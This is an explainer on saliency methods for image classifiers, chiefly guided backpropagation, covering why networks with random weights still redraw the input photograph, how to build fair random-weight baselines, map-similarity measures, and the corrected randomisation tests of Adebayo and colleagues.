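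A photograph can remain recognisable even without this matching of filters on the way back. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017), He, Wang and colleagues passed images through the early layers of a random VGG-16 and then through a second random network that enlarged the result to the original size. The second network shared no weights with the first and had no record of which units had fired. The output still showed the contours of a cat after three blocks of convolutional layers, and a very rough outline after four. The reconstructions improved with more channels and worsened with larger filters.

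He and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a slightly simplified network. As the number of channels grows, each output pixel approaches a constant times a weighted length of the image region beneath it, treated as a vector of pixel values. Random filters respond more strongly, on average, to patches of greater length, and convolution keeps the responses in their places. The result is a blurred map of where the image is bright. Larger filters blur it more, which fits the experiment. Convolution therefore helps make the picture recognisable by supplying enough hidden units and by preserving the layout of the image.

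### Pooling, depth and hidden units

Max-pooling makes the deconvnet redraw the photograph too. A filter outputs zero after the ReLU wherever it does not fire, so the largest value in a pooling window is usually at a position where the filter fired. The deconvnet's switches send signals back only to the positions of these largest values, so they mostly enforce the forward condition that the deconvnet otherwise lacks.

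When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random convolutional network, the deconvnet's noise turned into a recognisable cat. The guided picture and the gradient map behaved as before. This also fits the earlier finding that the deconvnet failed in a trained network without switches. But the switches are an imperfect substitute for a record of which filters fired. They record a position even in a window where nothing fired, and they omit a filter that fired less strongly than its neighbour. The group suggests that these mismatches cause the texture-like pattern often seen in deconvnet pictures.

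Making the network deeper changes the pictures little. The guided and deconvnet pictures from the random VGG-16 reproduced even the fine detail of the tabby, and the group obtained similar results with photographs of two dogs, a panda and a forest. A random ResNet-50 also gave similar pictures, but with a grid-like texture. The group suspects that this texture comes from the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

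These experiments start from class scores, but the theorem's argument also applies to a second-layer unit, which covers fewer positions. In VGG-16, such a unit sees 5 × 5 pixels. The central pixel belongs to nine first-layer patches, while a corner pixel belongs to only one. By the estimate above, the noise in an untrained network is about 0.7 times the signal at the centre and 2 times at the corners. The unit's picture should therefore be a rough copy of its 5 × 5 input that fades into noise towards the edges. Units in higher layers have larger receptive fields, where most pixels belong to nine first-layer patches, so their copies should be easier to recognise.

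To extend the theorem to deep networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signals reaching the first layer from above still behave like independent normal variables with mean zero. This treats each weight as unrelated to whether its own unit fires. The dependence is small for a single weight, but the theorem works by adding up many such dependences, so ignoring them one layer higher is risky. Zheng and colleagues address this problem and conclude that the dependence improves the recovery.

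### Alignment that builds up layer by layer

Zheng and colleagues measure recovery by alignment, which is the cosine between the map and the input image. The two-pixel example from the previous section, with the image (1, 2), gives an idea of how much the backward rule matters:

| | Map | Dot product with image | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Deconvnet | (4, −2) | 0 | 0 |
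| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |

The guided rule scores higher than the gradient because it increases the dot product between the backward signal and the layer's activations. In any network without added constants, the ordinary derivative keeps this dot product the same from layer to layer. In the example, it is 1 at the top, where the unit's value is 1, and still 1 at the pixels. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a negative backward signal at a unit that is on always lowers the dot product. The guided rule raises it by removing these negative signals at every ReLU. A larger dot product does not guarantee a larger cosine, since the map's length also changes, so the group needed further theorems to show that the map approaches the image.

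They call any rule that raises the dot product in this way a "negative filtering rule". The class includes guided backpropagation and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, for which *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) offers a different explanation.

The first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues to every rule in this class. It also no longer requires the weights to be normally distributed, only isotropic, meaning that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. Isotropy is enough because it makes the sideways parts of the firing filters cancel.

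The second theorem explains the effect of depth. If the backward signal arriving at a hidden layer is proportional to that layer's activations, the map below it aligns with the image at least as well as a map made from an unrelated random signal. So each layer that uses the guided rule makes the backward signal more like the activations, which helps the layer beneath it. The proof requires filters of equal length at right angles to each other. Random filters with many weights come close to this, as the group confirmed for a random VGG-16.

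To test the build-up, Zheng and colleagues used the guided rule in the top few layers of VGG-16 and the ordinary gradient in the rest. The alignment of the final map rose as they extended the guided rule to lower layers. It rose further when they replaced the signal at a hidden layer with the activations themselves, as the second theorem predicts. The build-up also occurred in a trained VGG-16, but the alignment was weaker. The trained network's filters resemble each other more and vary more in length, which violates the theorem's conditions.

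#### Ring-shaped, Gaussian and uniform weights

The two theories differ on weights that are isotropic but not Gaussian. The group drew the weights of VGG-16 from three distributions: a Gaussian, a uniform distribution on a ring, and a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 for each weight separately. The ring is isotropic, but the third distribution fills a square in two dimensions, so it reaches further along the diagonals than along the axes. The prediction was that the ring would do as well as the Gaussian and that the square would do worse.

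The measurements agreed. Ring and Gaussian weights gave similar alignment, and separately drawn uniform weights gave much less for every rule tested. All three kinds of weights still produced recognisable pictures, but the uniform weights distorted the colours.

This result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is surprisingly large. When a filter has at least 27 weights, w · x is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to normal whether the weights are normal or uniform. In both cases, the average firing filter should point almost exactly along a typical patch. Another difference between the distributions, such as their spread, may have contributed. He and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct images from a random VGG-16 and could see no difference between Gaussian, uniform, logistic and Laplace weights with a small spread. Only a Gaussian with a standard deviation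 of 1 gave a visibly different result. Adebayo and colleagues also got identical test results with uniform weights.

In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random replacement had left them nearly unchanged. Guided backpropagation is therefore sensitive to some changes in the upper layers, but not to random replacement, because new random filters redraw the patch as well as the old ones did.

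### What training changes

Nie and colleagues describe trained filters as occupying a small part of the space of possible patches, which leaves "dead zones" of patches on which no filter fires. Many first-layer filters are edge detectors, so a patch of plain sky or wall is likely to fall into a dead zone and disappear from the picture. Higher layers remove more patterns. The picture is therefore a partial recovery, in which the surviving patches look much as they do in the photograph and the others are blank.

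This explains why a guided picture from a trained network typically shows sharp outlines on an empty background. The group compared such pictures with those of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation also removed some of the background's edges. The outlines alone are therefore weak evidence of learning, although which edges remain does depend on the trained weights. In partly trained networks, the convolutional layers accounted for this selection.

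Other work also found that trained filters usually discard more of the image than random ones, though the difference varies between models. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the patches entering a convolutional layer from the layer's output, using the same patches for trained and random filters. Averaged over layers, trained filters preserved less of the patches' variance in 10 of 13 models. The difference was 10 percentage points in AlexNet, 3 in VGG-16 and 0.3 in ResNet-50. In ResNet-18 trained on small images, the trained filters preserved more.

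In a control relevant to dead zones, they adjusted random filters so that each fired as often as the corresponding trained filter. This lowered recoverability in all 13 models, so how often filters fire affects how much of the input survives.

Small losses can accumulate over many layers. He et al. trained decoders to reconstruct whole images from different depths of VGG-16, and the error grew slowly with depth if the filters were random and steeply if they were trained. In AlexNet, the difference between random and trained filters was very small at the one depth they compared.

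A fitted decoder can also recover more than guided backpropagation does, because it can combine a layer's outputs in any linear way. Guided backpropagation can only add up the filters that fired, using weights from the layers above. A detail missing from its picture may therefore still be present in the layer's outputs.

### Do the pictures show what the network uses?

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation essentially recovers the image and is, in principle, unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues accept most of the mathematics but interpret it more favourably. In their view, the map shows the information from the input that the network uses, because it consists of the filters that fired, but it does not score each pixel's importance.

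They use this reading to trace where a trained VGG-16 loses information. If the backward signal starts from a hidden layer's activations, anything missing from the map must have been lost below that layer. For a photograph of a bird, even these maps lacked colour, so they attribute its loss to the lower layers. The maps still showed the branches in the background, which vanished only in the full guided map, and this suggests that the higher layers removed them. They did the same with a photograph of a loupe that the network had labelled as a tub. As they included more layers, colour and background faded, and a drain and a human figure came to dominate the map.

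The group also rescaled guided maps to the brightness range of the original photographs, fed them back into a ResNet-18 with 92.47 per cent accuracy on small photographs, and measured how much the evidence for the class changed. The images fell into two clusters. In one, the map alone contained enough information for the network to reach nearly the same decision as it did from the photograph. In the other, the decision changed considerably. The network was more often right about the images in the first cluster.

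Another test used networks with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network output a class the attacker chose, so the experimenters knew what the network was using. The guided maps highlighted the trigger for all four kinds of backdoor, but feeding the map back into the network reproduced the decision for only two.

Input recovery also predicts much of the evidence for the favourable reading. An untrained network would redraw a visible trigger along with everything else in the photograph, although it has learned nothing about either. A map without colour does not prove that the network ignores colour, because the guided rule can lose details that a layer still carries. If the map contains information about learning, it lies in the difference between what the trained network and an untrained one redraw from the same photograph.

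## Building a random baseline for a unit's picture

To find that difference for a single unit, a researcher has to choose a random filter to compare it with, the patches to use and a way to judge whether two pictures are alike. These choices can make a trained filter look more or less impressive than it is.

### Three rows of pictures

Suppose that a filter in a trained network seems to detect wheels. The usual evidence is a row of guided backpropagation pictures of the ten patches that activate the filter most strongly. An untrained copy of the network can supply two more rows:

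| Row | Weights behind the picture | Network that chose the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random, same patches | Random | Trained |
| Random, own patches | Random | Random |

The trained row and the same-patch row differ only in their weights. If both show wheels but only the trained row has blank backgrounds, training accounts for the blank backgrounds, and the wheels would have appeared without it.

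The own-patch row repeats the whole procedure, including the search for top patches, in an untrained network, so it shows how orderly a row can look without training. The two random rows use the same weights on different patches, so comparing them shows how much the choice of patches contributes. Comparing the trained row only with the own-patch row is less informative, because both the weights and the patches change.

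Running the random filter's top patches through the trained network is also useful, because a real wheel detector should respond weakly to most of them. The activations need to appear next to the pictures, since rescaling hides them.

### Consistency that comes from the patches

Yu and colleagues interpreted some filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 as responding to car windows, bonnets and wheels, and others as responding to dogs of different appearances or poses. They used the deconvnet to redraw the top patches for each filter. Each filter's pictures look consistent, but a method that redraws its input will turn ten patches of wheels into ten pictures of wheels whatever the filter has learned.

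A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that two patches have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and that a random network's picture of each patch has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that patch. If the errors in the two pictures are unrelated, the pictures will have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81. Their errors may well be similar, because both pictures come from the same random network, and this would make the pictures even more alike.

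The choice of patches can still be good evidence of learning. A filter that picks out ten wheels from a million photographs has probably learned something about wheels. But the patches provide this evidence without a backward pass. The guided pictures add to it only if they show something the patches don't, such as which part of each patch mattered.

The top patches for a random filter also resemble each other, though in simpler ways. The response of a first-layer filter w to a patch x is ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The top patches therefore have large pixel values and point in roughly the direction of w, which makes them similar to each other. If a random filter's largest weights happen to be in the red channel, its top patches will tend to be red.

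The consistency of the patches can be measured separately from that of the pictures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores a unit by the average similarity between all pairs of its top five images. It measures similarity in three ways: by average colour, by LPIPS (a perceptual measure that compares images by their features in a trained network), and by whether the images share a class label. Computing such a score on the raw patches of trained and random filters shows how much consistency the selection alone produces. Matching labels are better evidence of learning than matching colours, since a random filter can easily favour a colour.

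The perceptual score, LPIPS, is only a rough substitute for a human viewer. Klindt and colleagues used it to predict people's choices in an earlier experiment, and it scored at most 0.71 for the early layers of a ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What to hold fixed and what to vary

A fair comparison keeps everything except the weights the same:

- the architecture, including strides, pooling and padding
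- the patches and their preprocessing
- the layer and the unit's position in it
- the backward rule and the point where the backward pass starts
- the crop, the treatment of signs and the rule for rescaling

The backward pass should start before the unit's own ReLU in both the trained and the random network. If the random weights are centred on zero and there are no biases, a random unit has an even chance of being off for any patch. Starting after the ReLU would then leave about half of the random pictures blank, and the trained filter would look better than those just because they were blank.

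Each map should be divided by its own maximum, or by a high percentile if a few extreme pixels would otherwise make the rest too dim. The same rule should apply to all pictures. A shared brightness scale would not be meaningful, because the raw size of a random network's map is arbitrary. In VGG-16 without biases, for example, doubling every random weight multiplies the map for a unit in the thirteenth convolutional layer by 2¹³ = 8,192 but leaves its pattern unchanged.

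The baseline should use many random filters, drawn from more than one random network. Channel 37 of a random network has no special connection to channel 37 of the trained one, so its picture is one draw from many. Fifty channels from the same random network aren't enough either, because they share all the layers beneath them, and a chance feature of those layers can affect all fifty pictures.

Several random seeds are necessary for the baseline. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, recommend averaging over several initialisations because they found that accuracy could vary considerably between random networks. In their experiments on the number of channels, He and colleagues generated 30 random networks for each setting, tested each network on 50 photographs, and reported the mean and standard deviation.

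A researcher can turn the comparison into a simple statistical test by mixing one trained picture with 19 random ones of the same patch and asking someone who hasn't seen them to pick the odd one out. A guess would be right one time in twenty, so a correct choice is significant at the 5 per cent level. Repeating the test with randomly chosen filters gives a fairer result than using only those with the most attractive pictures. Success shows that the picture depends on training, though the viewer may have recognised only the blank background.

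### Weights, biases and normalisation values

Most experiments draw the random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the distribution's exact shape has usually mattered little. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, the spread doesn't matter because it only scales the map's values. Nie and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1, and Adebayo and colleagues used 0.01 for a small digit-recognition network. Without biases, both choices would give the same picture from the same random draw.

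Biases change this, because a filter with bias b fires when w · x is greater than −b. A large positive bias therefore makes a filter fire on almost every patch. Guided backpropagation then also adds up filters for which w · x is negative, so the filters mostly cancel and the picture turns to noise. If the biases are large and negative, almost no filters fire and the picture is blank. A researcher who randomises the weights but keeps the trained biases may get a poor random picture for these reasons, which are unrelated to learning, particularly if the random weights are small.

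Batch normalisation raises the same problem. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Published tests differ on whether to reset these values. In Inception v3, a large image classifier, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised the biases and batch-normalisation variables along with the filters. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares many methods for explaining image classifiers, drew new weights and biases but kept the trained normalisation values, so its "fully randomised" networks still contain some trained values.

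Keeping the trained network's batch-normalisation values when randomising its weights can have large effects. In one study, the output of a randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on which regions of the image were visible. One possible reason is that the stored means and standard deviations fit the signals produced by the trained weights rather than the random ones. A cleaner baseline resets the scales and shifts to their starting values, then passes a few hundred images through the random network to re-estimate the means and standard deviations.

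#### Shuffling the trained weights

A researcher can shuffle the trained weights instead of drawing new ones. Shuffling keeps the exact values, including any unusually large ones, and changes only their arrangement. Any change in the picture is therefore due to the arrangement of the weights, not their distribution.

Shuffling weights within each filter, rather than across a whole layer, preserves the sum of each filter's weights. Many edge detectors have weights that add up to about zero, so both they and their shuffled versions barely respond to a uniform grey patch. The shuffled network can therefore leave flat areas blank, as a trained one does. This makes it a stricter baseline than fresh random weights, because a trained network's picture can't look better merely by having an empty background. Shuffling is less useful for very small filters. For example, a filter with weights −1 and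 1 detects edges in either order.

### Replacing only some of the layers

A fully random network shows whether training matters, but not which layers matter. Nie and colleagues studied this with two kinds of partly trained VGG-16. In one, they loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. In the other, they loaded the trained weights everywhere except in one layer. They made guided pictures of the strongest class score in each network:

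| Layers with random weights | Guided picture |
|---|---|
| All after the first convolutional layer | Much of the photograph remains |
| All after the first layer of the fifth convolutional block | Most of the background is gone |
| None | Almost the same as in the previous row |
| Only the first convolutional layer | Blurry |
| Only the first layer of the third block | Clean, but with much of the background |
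| Only the first layer of the fifth block | Clean, with no background |

The early convolutional layers had the largest effect, and the dense layers at the top had hardly any. The same pattern appeared with several other photographs. The blur makes sense, because a guided picture is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, and random filters lack the sharp edges of trained ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers and reported that guided maps remained almost unchanged, whichever layer they chose. The two reports may differ mainly in emphasis. A picture with a blurred outline or a little more background still shows the same bird, and both groups judged such pictures partly by eye. Results from networks with one random layer are also hard to interpret, because the layers above it receive signals that they were never trained on. A change in the picture may reflect the loss of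 that layer's filters or the disruption of the layers above it.

The layers above a convolutional unit don't affect its picture, so only the unit's own filter and the layers beneath it need replacing. The most specific baseline randomises the unit's own filter and keeps all lower layers trained. The last row of the table suggests that this baseline would be hard to beat in a deep layer, where even a random filter may produce a clean outline on an empty background. In that case, the outline is evidence that the lower layers have learned something, but it is little evidence about the filter under study.

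A related baseline replaces the filter's channel with a random combination of trained channels from the same layer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) tried this on a network trained to read handwritten digits. The images that most strongly activated a random combination seemed to share a meaning, such as a similar stroke in the same place, just as much as those for a single unit. Top images alone therefore gave no evidence that single units were more meaningful than random combinations.

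*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure. It compared the areas where a channel was active with areas people had labelled with particular concepts. In an AlexNet convolutional layer with 256 channels, single channels matched most concepts better than random combinations of channels did. Random combinations are therefore a useful check on claims about one filter, but judging whether a row of images looks similar may be too weak a test to reveal the difference.

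### Why random networks are demanding baselines

Any picture that resembles the photograph will beat pure noise. A convolutional network with random weights is a much harder baseline to beat, because its pictures also resemble the photograph and its units already respond more strongly to some patterns than to others.

Saxe and colleagues worked out these preferences for a simple unit that applies one filter at every position in its receptive field, squares the responses and adds them up. As an example, the filter can have the arbitrary weights 2 and −1, and the image can be four pixels in a ring, with the last pixel next to the first. Each image below has length 1 as a vector, so none has an advantage from larger pixel values.

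| Image | Filter responses | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| One bright pixel: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 0, 0, −1 | 5 |
| Stripes: (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5 | 9 |

No image of length 1 activates the unit more strongly than the stripes do. Every image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the filter strengthens or weakens each wave by a fixed factor. The unit's activation is a weighted average of the squares of these factors, so it is largest when the image consists entirely of the wave with the largest factor.

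Saxe and colleagues proved that this holds for any filter whose strongest frequency isn't zero (uniform brightness). The stripes can start anywhere, so the unit also tolerates small shifts. When the image doesn't wrap around, as in ordinary networks, stripes are still close to the best possible input, and they get closer as the unit's receptive field grows. A random unit of this kind can therefore respond most strongly to stripes, much like a learned edge detector, and its top patches may look consistent. The theorem doesn't directly cover networks like VGG-16, which use ReLUs and max-pooling instead of squares and sums.

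These untrained features are also useful for recognition. With 48 random filters, Saxe and colleagues correctly classified 95.2 per cent of images in NORB, a set of photographs of toys, while an earlier convolutional network with trained filters had reached 94.4 per cent. Training helped more on small greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles, where their best random architecture reached 53.2 per cent and their best trained one 59.5 per cent. They suggested that researchers report the performance of random weights to separate what the architecture contributes from what learning adds.

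Adebayo and colleagues cite *Deep image prior* by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) as further evidence that architecture matters. There, a network that starts with random weights and trains only on one damaged image can remove noise, increase the resolution or fill in missing parts. The architecture evidently makes some images easier to produce than others. A guided picture can therefore look like a natural image partly because of how the network is built.

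The same problem occurs in research on language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which search a network's activations for interpretable features, and found that automatic interpretability scores for these features were surprisingly similar in trained and random models. One explanation the paper offers is that the input already has the relevant structure and random networks largely preserve it.

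*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found features by a different method and separated trained from random models more clearly. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 in three random models and 0.76 to 0.84 in their trained versions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities in the input that survive random weights. But 11 of 175 features in one random model still passed the 0.75 threshold, and this control used only one seed.

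### Measuring how similar two maps are

Comparing pictures by eye becomes impractical with many filters and seeds. Adebayo and colleagues used three measures that have since become common.

Spearman correlation compares the order of the pixels. It replaces each value with its rank and then correlates the ranks. If there are no ties, the result for n pixels is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

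The treatment of signs can change the result completely. Take the maps (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1) and (−0.8, 0.6, −0.3, 0.05), and give rank 1 to the smallest value:

| | Ranks in the first map | Ranks in the second map | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Signed values | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 20 | −1 |

The Spearman correlation between the maps is 1 for absolute values, because the pixels have the same order of importance in both, and −1 for signed values, because the direction of each pixel's effect is reversed. Both results are correct, so anyone reporting a Spearman correlation has to state which version they used. The signed version is more relevant to a claim about the pattern a unit prefers, as is a signed display.

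The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. For one window, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean values in the two windows, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, s₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The parts with the means compare brightness and the other parts compare patterns.

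SSIM is meant for images without negative values, and it can give strange results for signed maps. If we treat the two four-pixel maps as one window and use the standard constants, the brightness part and the pattern part are both about −0.97, so SSIM, their product, is +0.94. If we first shift the values so that zero becomes mid-grey, as in a signed display, the brightness part becomes positive and SSIM is −0.94. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM from signed maps, in windows 5 pixels wide. Anyone repeating their measurement should state how they scaled the maps.

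The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, describes the edges in a map. Here, "gradient" means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the derivative of the network's output. HOG divides the map into cells, which were 16 pixels wide in the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, and counts how much edge there is in each direction in each cell. The similarity of two maps is the ordinary correlation between their lists of counts. The common version ignores whether an edge goes from dark to light or from light to dark, so a map and its negative get a perfect score.

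A high HOG correlation can also come entirely from the photograph. *Playing the Network Backward* tested LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide regions of an image and fit a simple model to the changes in the network's output. It compared their maps before and after randomising the network, using 565 images. The results for VGG-16, with the plain gradient for comparison, were:

| Method | Spearman, absolute values | HOG |
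|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |

Both methods divide the photograph into regions along its visible edges, then give each region one value. Randomising the network changes these values, which lowers the Spearman correlation, but doesn't move the borders between regions. The HOG correlation stayed near 0.86 in a vision transformer as well. Guided backpropagation's maps also follow the photograph's edges, though for a different reason, so a high HOG correlation between two networks' maps is weak evidence that the networks have anything in common.

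A similarity score also needs a reference value. A better reference than random noise is the similarity between maps from two independently initialised random networks, because two guided maps of the same photograph are never as unrelated as a map and noise. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise and got values within 0.002 of zero on all their measures. If the two random networks' maps have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and the trained network's map has a correlation of 0.78 with them, training has made little measurable difference. A correlation of 0.3 between the trained and random maps would show a clear effect.

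*Playing the Network Backward* used this kind of baseline for a measure that compares the routes a backward calculation takes through two networks, from 0 for identical routes to 1 for no overlap. In 500 comparisons for each of three architectures, pairs of random networks averaged between 0.94 and 1, depending on the architecture and the version of the backward calculation. Where the average is 0.94, a trained network at a distance of 0.94 from a random one is only as far from it as another random network would be.

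## What the published randomisation tests found

Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known tests of guided backpropagation. They randomised a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the method's maps changed. A map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone. The maps hardly changed, so they concluded that the method fails. Part of that result came from a bug in their code, but later work has confirmed the rest.

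### The tests of 2018

The main tests used Inception v3, whose five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 93.9 per cent of ImageNet test images. Adebayo and colleagues divided the network into 17 blocks and randomised their weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the block nearest the output and worked towards the input, leaving each block random as they moved to the next, until no trained weights remained. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised one block at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

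Randomising only the last layer makes a network's classifications meaningless, so a map that explains a class score should change at the first step of the cascade. If it changes only near the end, it depends mainly on the early layers.

The group repeated both versions on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). One network had two convolutional layers and recognised 99.2 per cent of the test digits. Another had only fully connected layers and recognised 98.7 per cent.

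The data randomisation test also used the small networks. The group shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The group then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, which had learned to recognise digits. Because both networks are trained, this test avoids one weakness of using random weights, which is that a network with random weights may behave unlike any trained network.

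Besides the gradient map and guided backpropagation, the tests covered several other methods:

- Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel of the last convolutional layer, uses these averages as weights to add up the channels, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse map of regions.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.
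- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

| Method | What happened as the weights became random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Pass |
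| Guided backpropagation | The map stayed very similar | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map stayed very similar | Fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs were scrambled | Depends on the measure |

The researchers used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays to make a guided backpropagation map of one X-ray. They then made the same map with completely random weights and described the two as "virtually indistinguishable". A doctor who saw only one of the maps could not have told whether it came from the trained network.

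### How multiplying by the input hides a change

Gradient × input and integrated gradients can look unchanged because both multiply by the photograph, which is the same before and after randomisation. To study this effect in isolation, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and multiplied these by the input. A four-pixel example shows what happens:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
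|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Random gradient A | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Random gradient B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Input × A | 0.5 | −1.2 | 5.6 | −6.4 |
| Input × B | 0.9 | 1.0 | −4.8 | −12.8 |

The two gradients are unrelated, but their products with the input rank the pixels in the same order if we ignore signs, giving a Spearman correlation of 1. With signs, the correlation is only 0.2. Bright pixels have the largest absolute values in both products, so displays of those values would look much the same. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero and the product is therefore zero whatever the gradient is.

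In Inception v3, the signed Spearman correlation for these methods fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, although a bird in the photograph was still visible in the maps. So whether the methods pass depends on whether the sign matters for the claim someone wants to make.

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation.

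### The comparison with edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps side by side with the output of an edge detector, which has no trained weights and uses no information from a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. They also made new maps from a photograph with everything except its edges blanked out. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these looked much like the maps of the full photograph.

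The group warns that this resemblance can mislead a viewer through confirmation bias. A bird's edges are usually in the same place as whatever makes a network call it a bird. Someone who already knows the label sees the outline and accepts it as the reason for the label, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

To show how a network can act as an edge detector, the group analysed the one-filter network described earlier, whose gradient is constant over flat regions and changes near edges. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

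∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ,

where S is the network's output, k and m each run from −1 to 1, wₖₘ are the nine weights, and a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Nine units can be on or off in 2⁹ = 512 ways, so the map has at most 512 different values. In a flat region, all nine units are in the same state, while near an edge some are on and others off, which is why the gradient changes there.

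Guided backpropagation and the gradient give the same map for the one-filter network, so this derivation doesn't explain why guided backpropagation failed the test and the gradient passed. Their maps differ only when the backward signals include both positive and negative values, as in the input-recovery proof of Nie and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to networks with many convolutional layers.

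### A bug, and what survived it

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading test, their guided backpropagation maps did not match the published ones. They traced the difference to a bug in the 2018 code that left the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged while the early layers were being randomised, when they should have changed.

The original group accepted the correction. In a note headed "Guided Backprop Errata", published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues say that an earlier version of their paper had called guided backpropagation completely invariant to randomisation, and that "this is not the case". They updated the paper as well. The corrected finding has three parts:

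- Randomising the higher layers still leaves the map unchanged.
- Randomising the lower layers distorts it.
- The map from a completely random network still looks very similar to the input image.

The group says that its overall findings remain the same, but the corrected claim is weaker than the original. The group now claims only that the random network's map resembles the photograph, not that it is the same as the trained network's map. The two maps could therefore differ visibly, for example in blank backgrounds or sharper outlines.

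The correction also helps explain why two tests that randomised single layers gave different results. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided maps remained almost unchanged whichever layer was randomised, while Nie and colleagues got a blurry picture when they randomised only the first layer of VGG-16. If the same bug affected Adebayo and colleagues' single-layer test, Nie and colleagues' result is more reliable. Neither correction mentions the X-ray comparison, so it is unclear whether that example would look the same with working code.

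The finding that a class map made by guided backpropagation does not depend on the later layers still stands. Sixt and colleagues confirmed it with VGG-16, where the map stayed the same after they randomised the final fully connected layer. That layer determines which class gets the highest score, so a map that does not depend on it cannot explain the decision.

For a picture of a convolutional unit, the unit's own filter is the closest equivalent of the last layer. If the same pattern holds, replacing that filter would change the picture less than replacing the filters in the earliest layers.

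### Other methods that fail

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on a wider range of methods, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and 200 ImageNet validation images. They measured the similarity of the maps with SSIM. Most of the modified backpropagation methods failed:

| Failed | Passed |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | DeepLIFT |
| Deconvnet | |
| RectGrad | |
| Several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation | |
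| Deep Taylor decomposition | |
| Excitation backpropagation | |
| PatternAttribution | |

The methods fell into two clear groups. SSIM stayed close to 1 for one group even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised, while the other group's maps changed. The same groups appeared with ResNet-50, and when maps for the correct class were compared with maps for a randomly chosen class.

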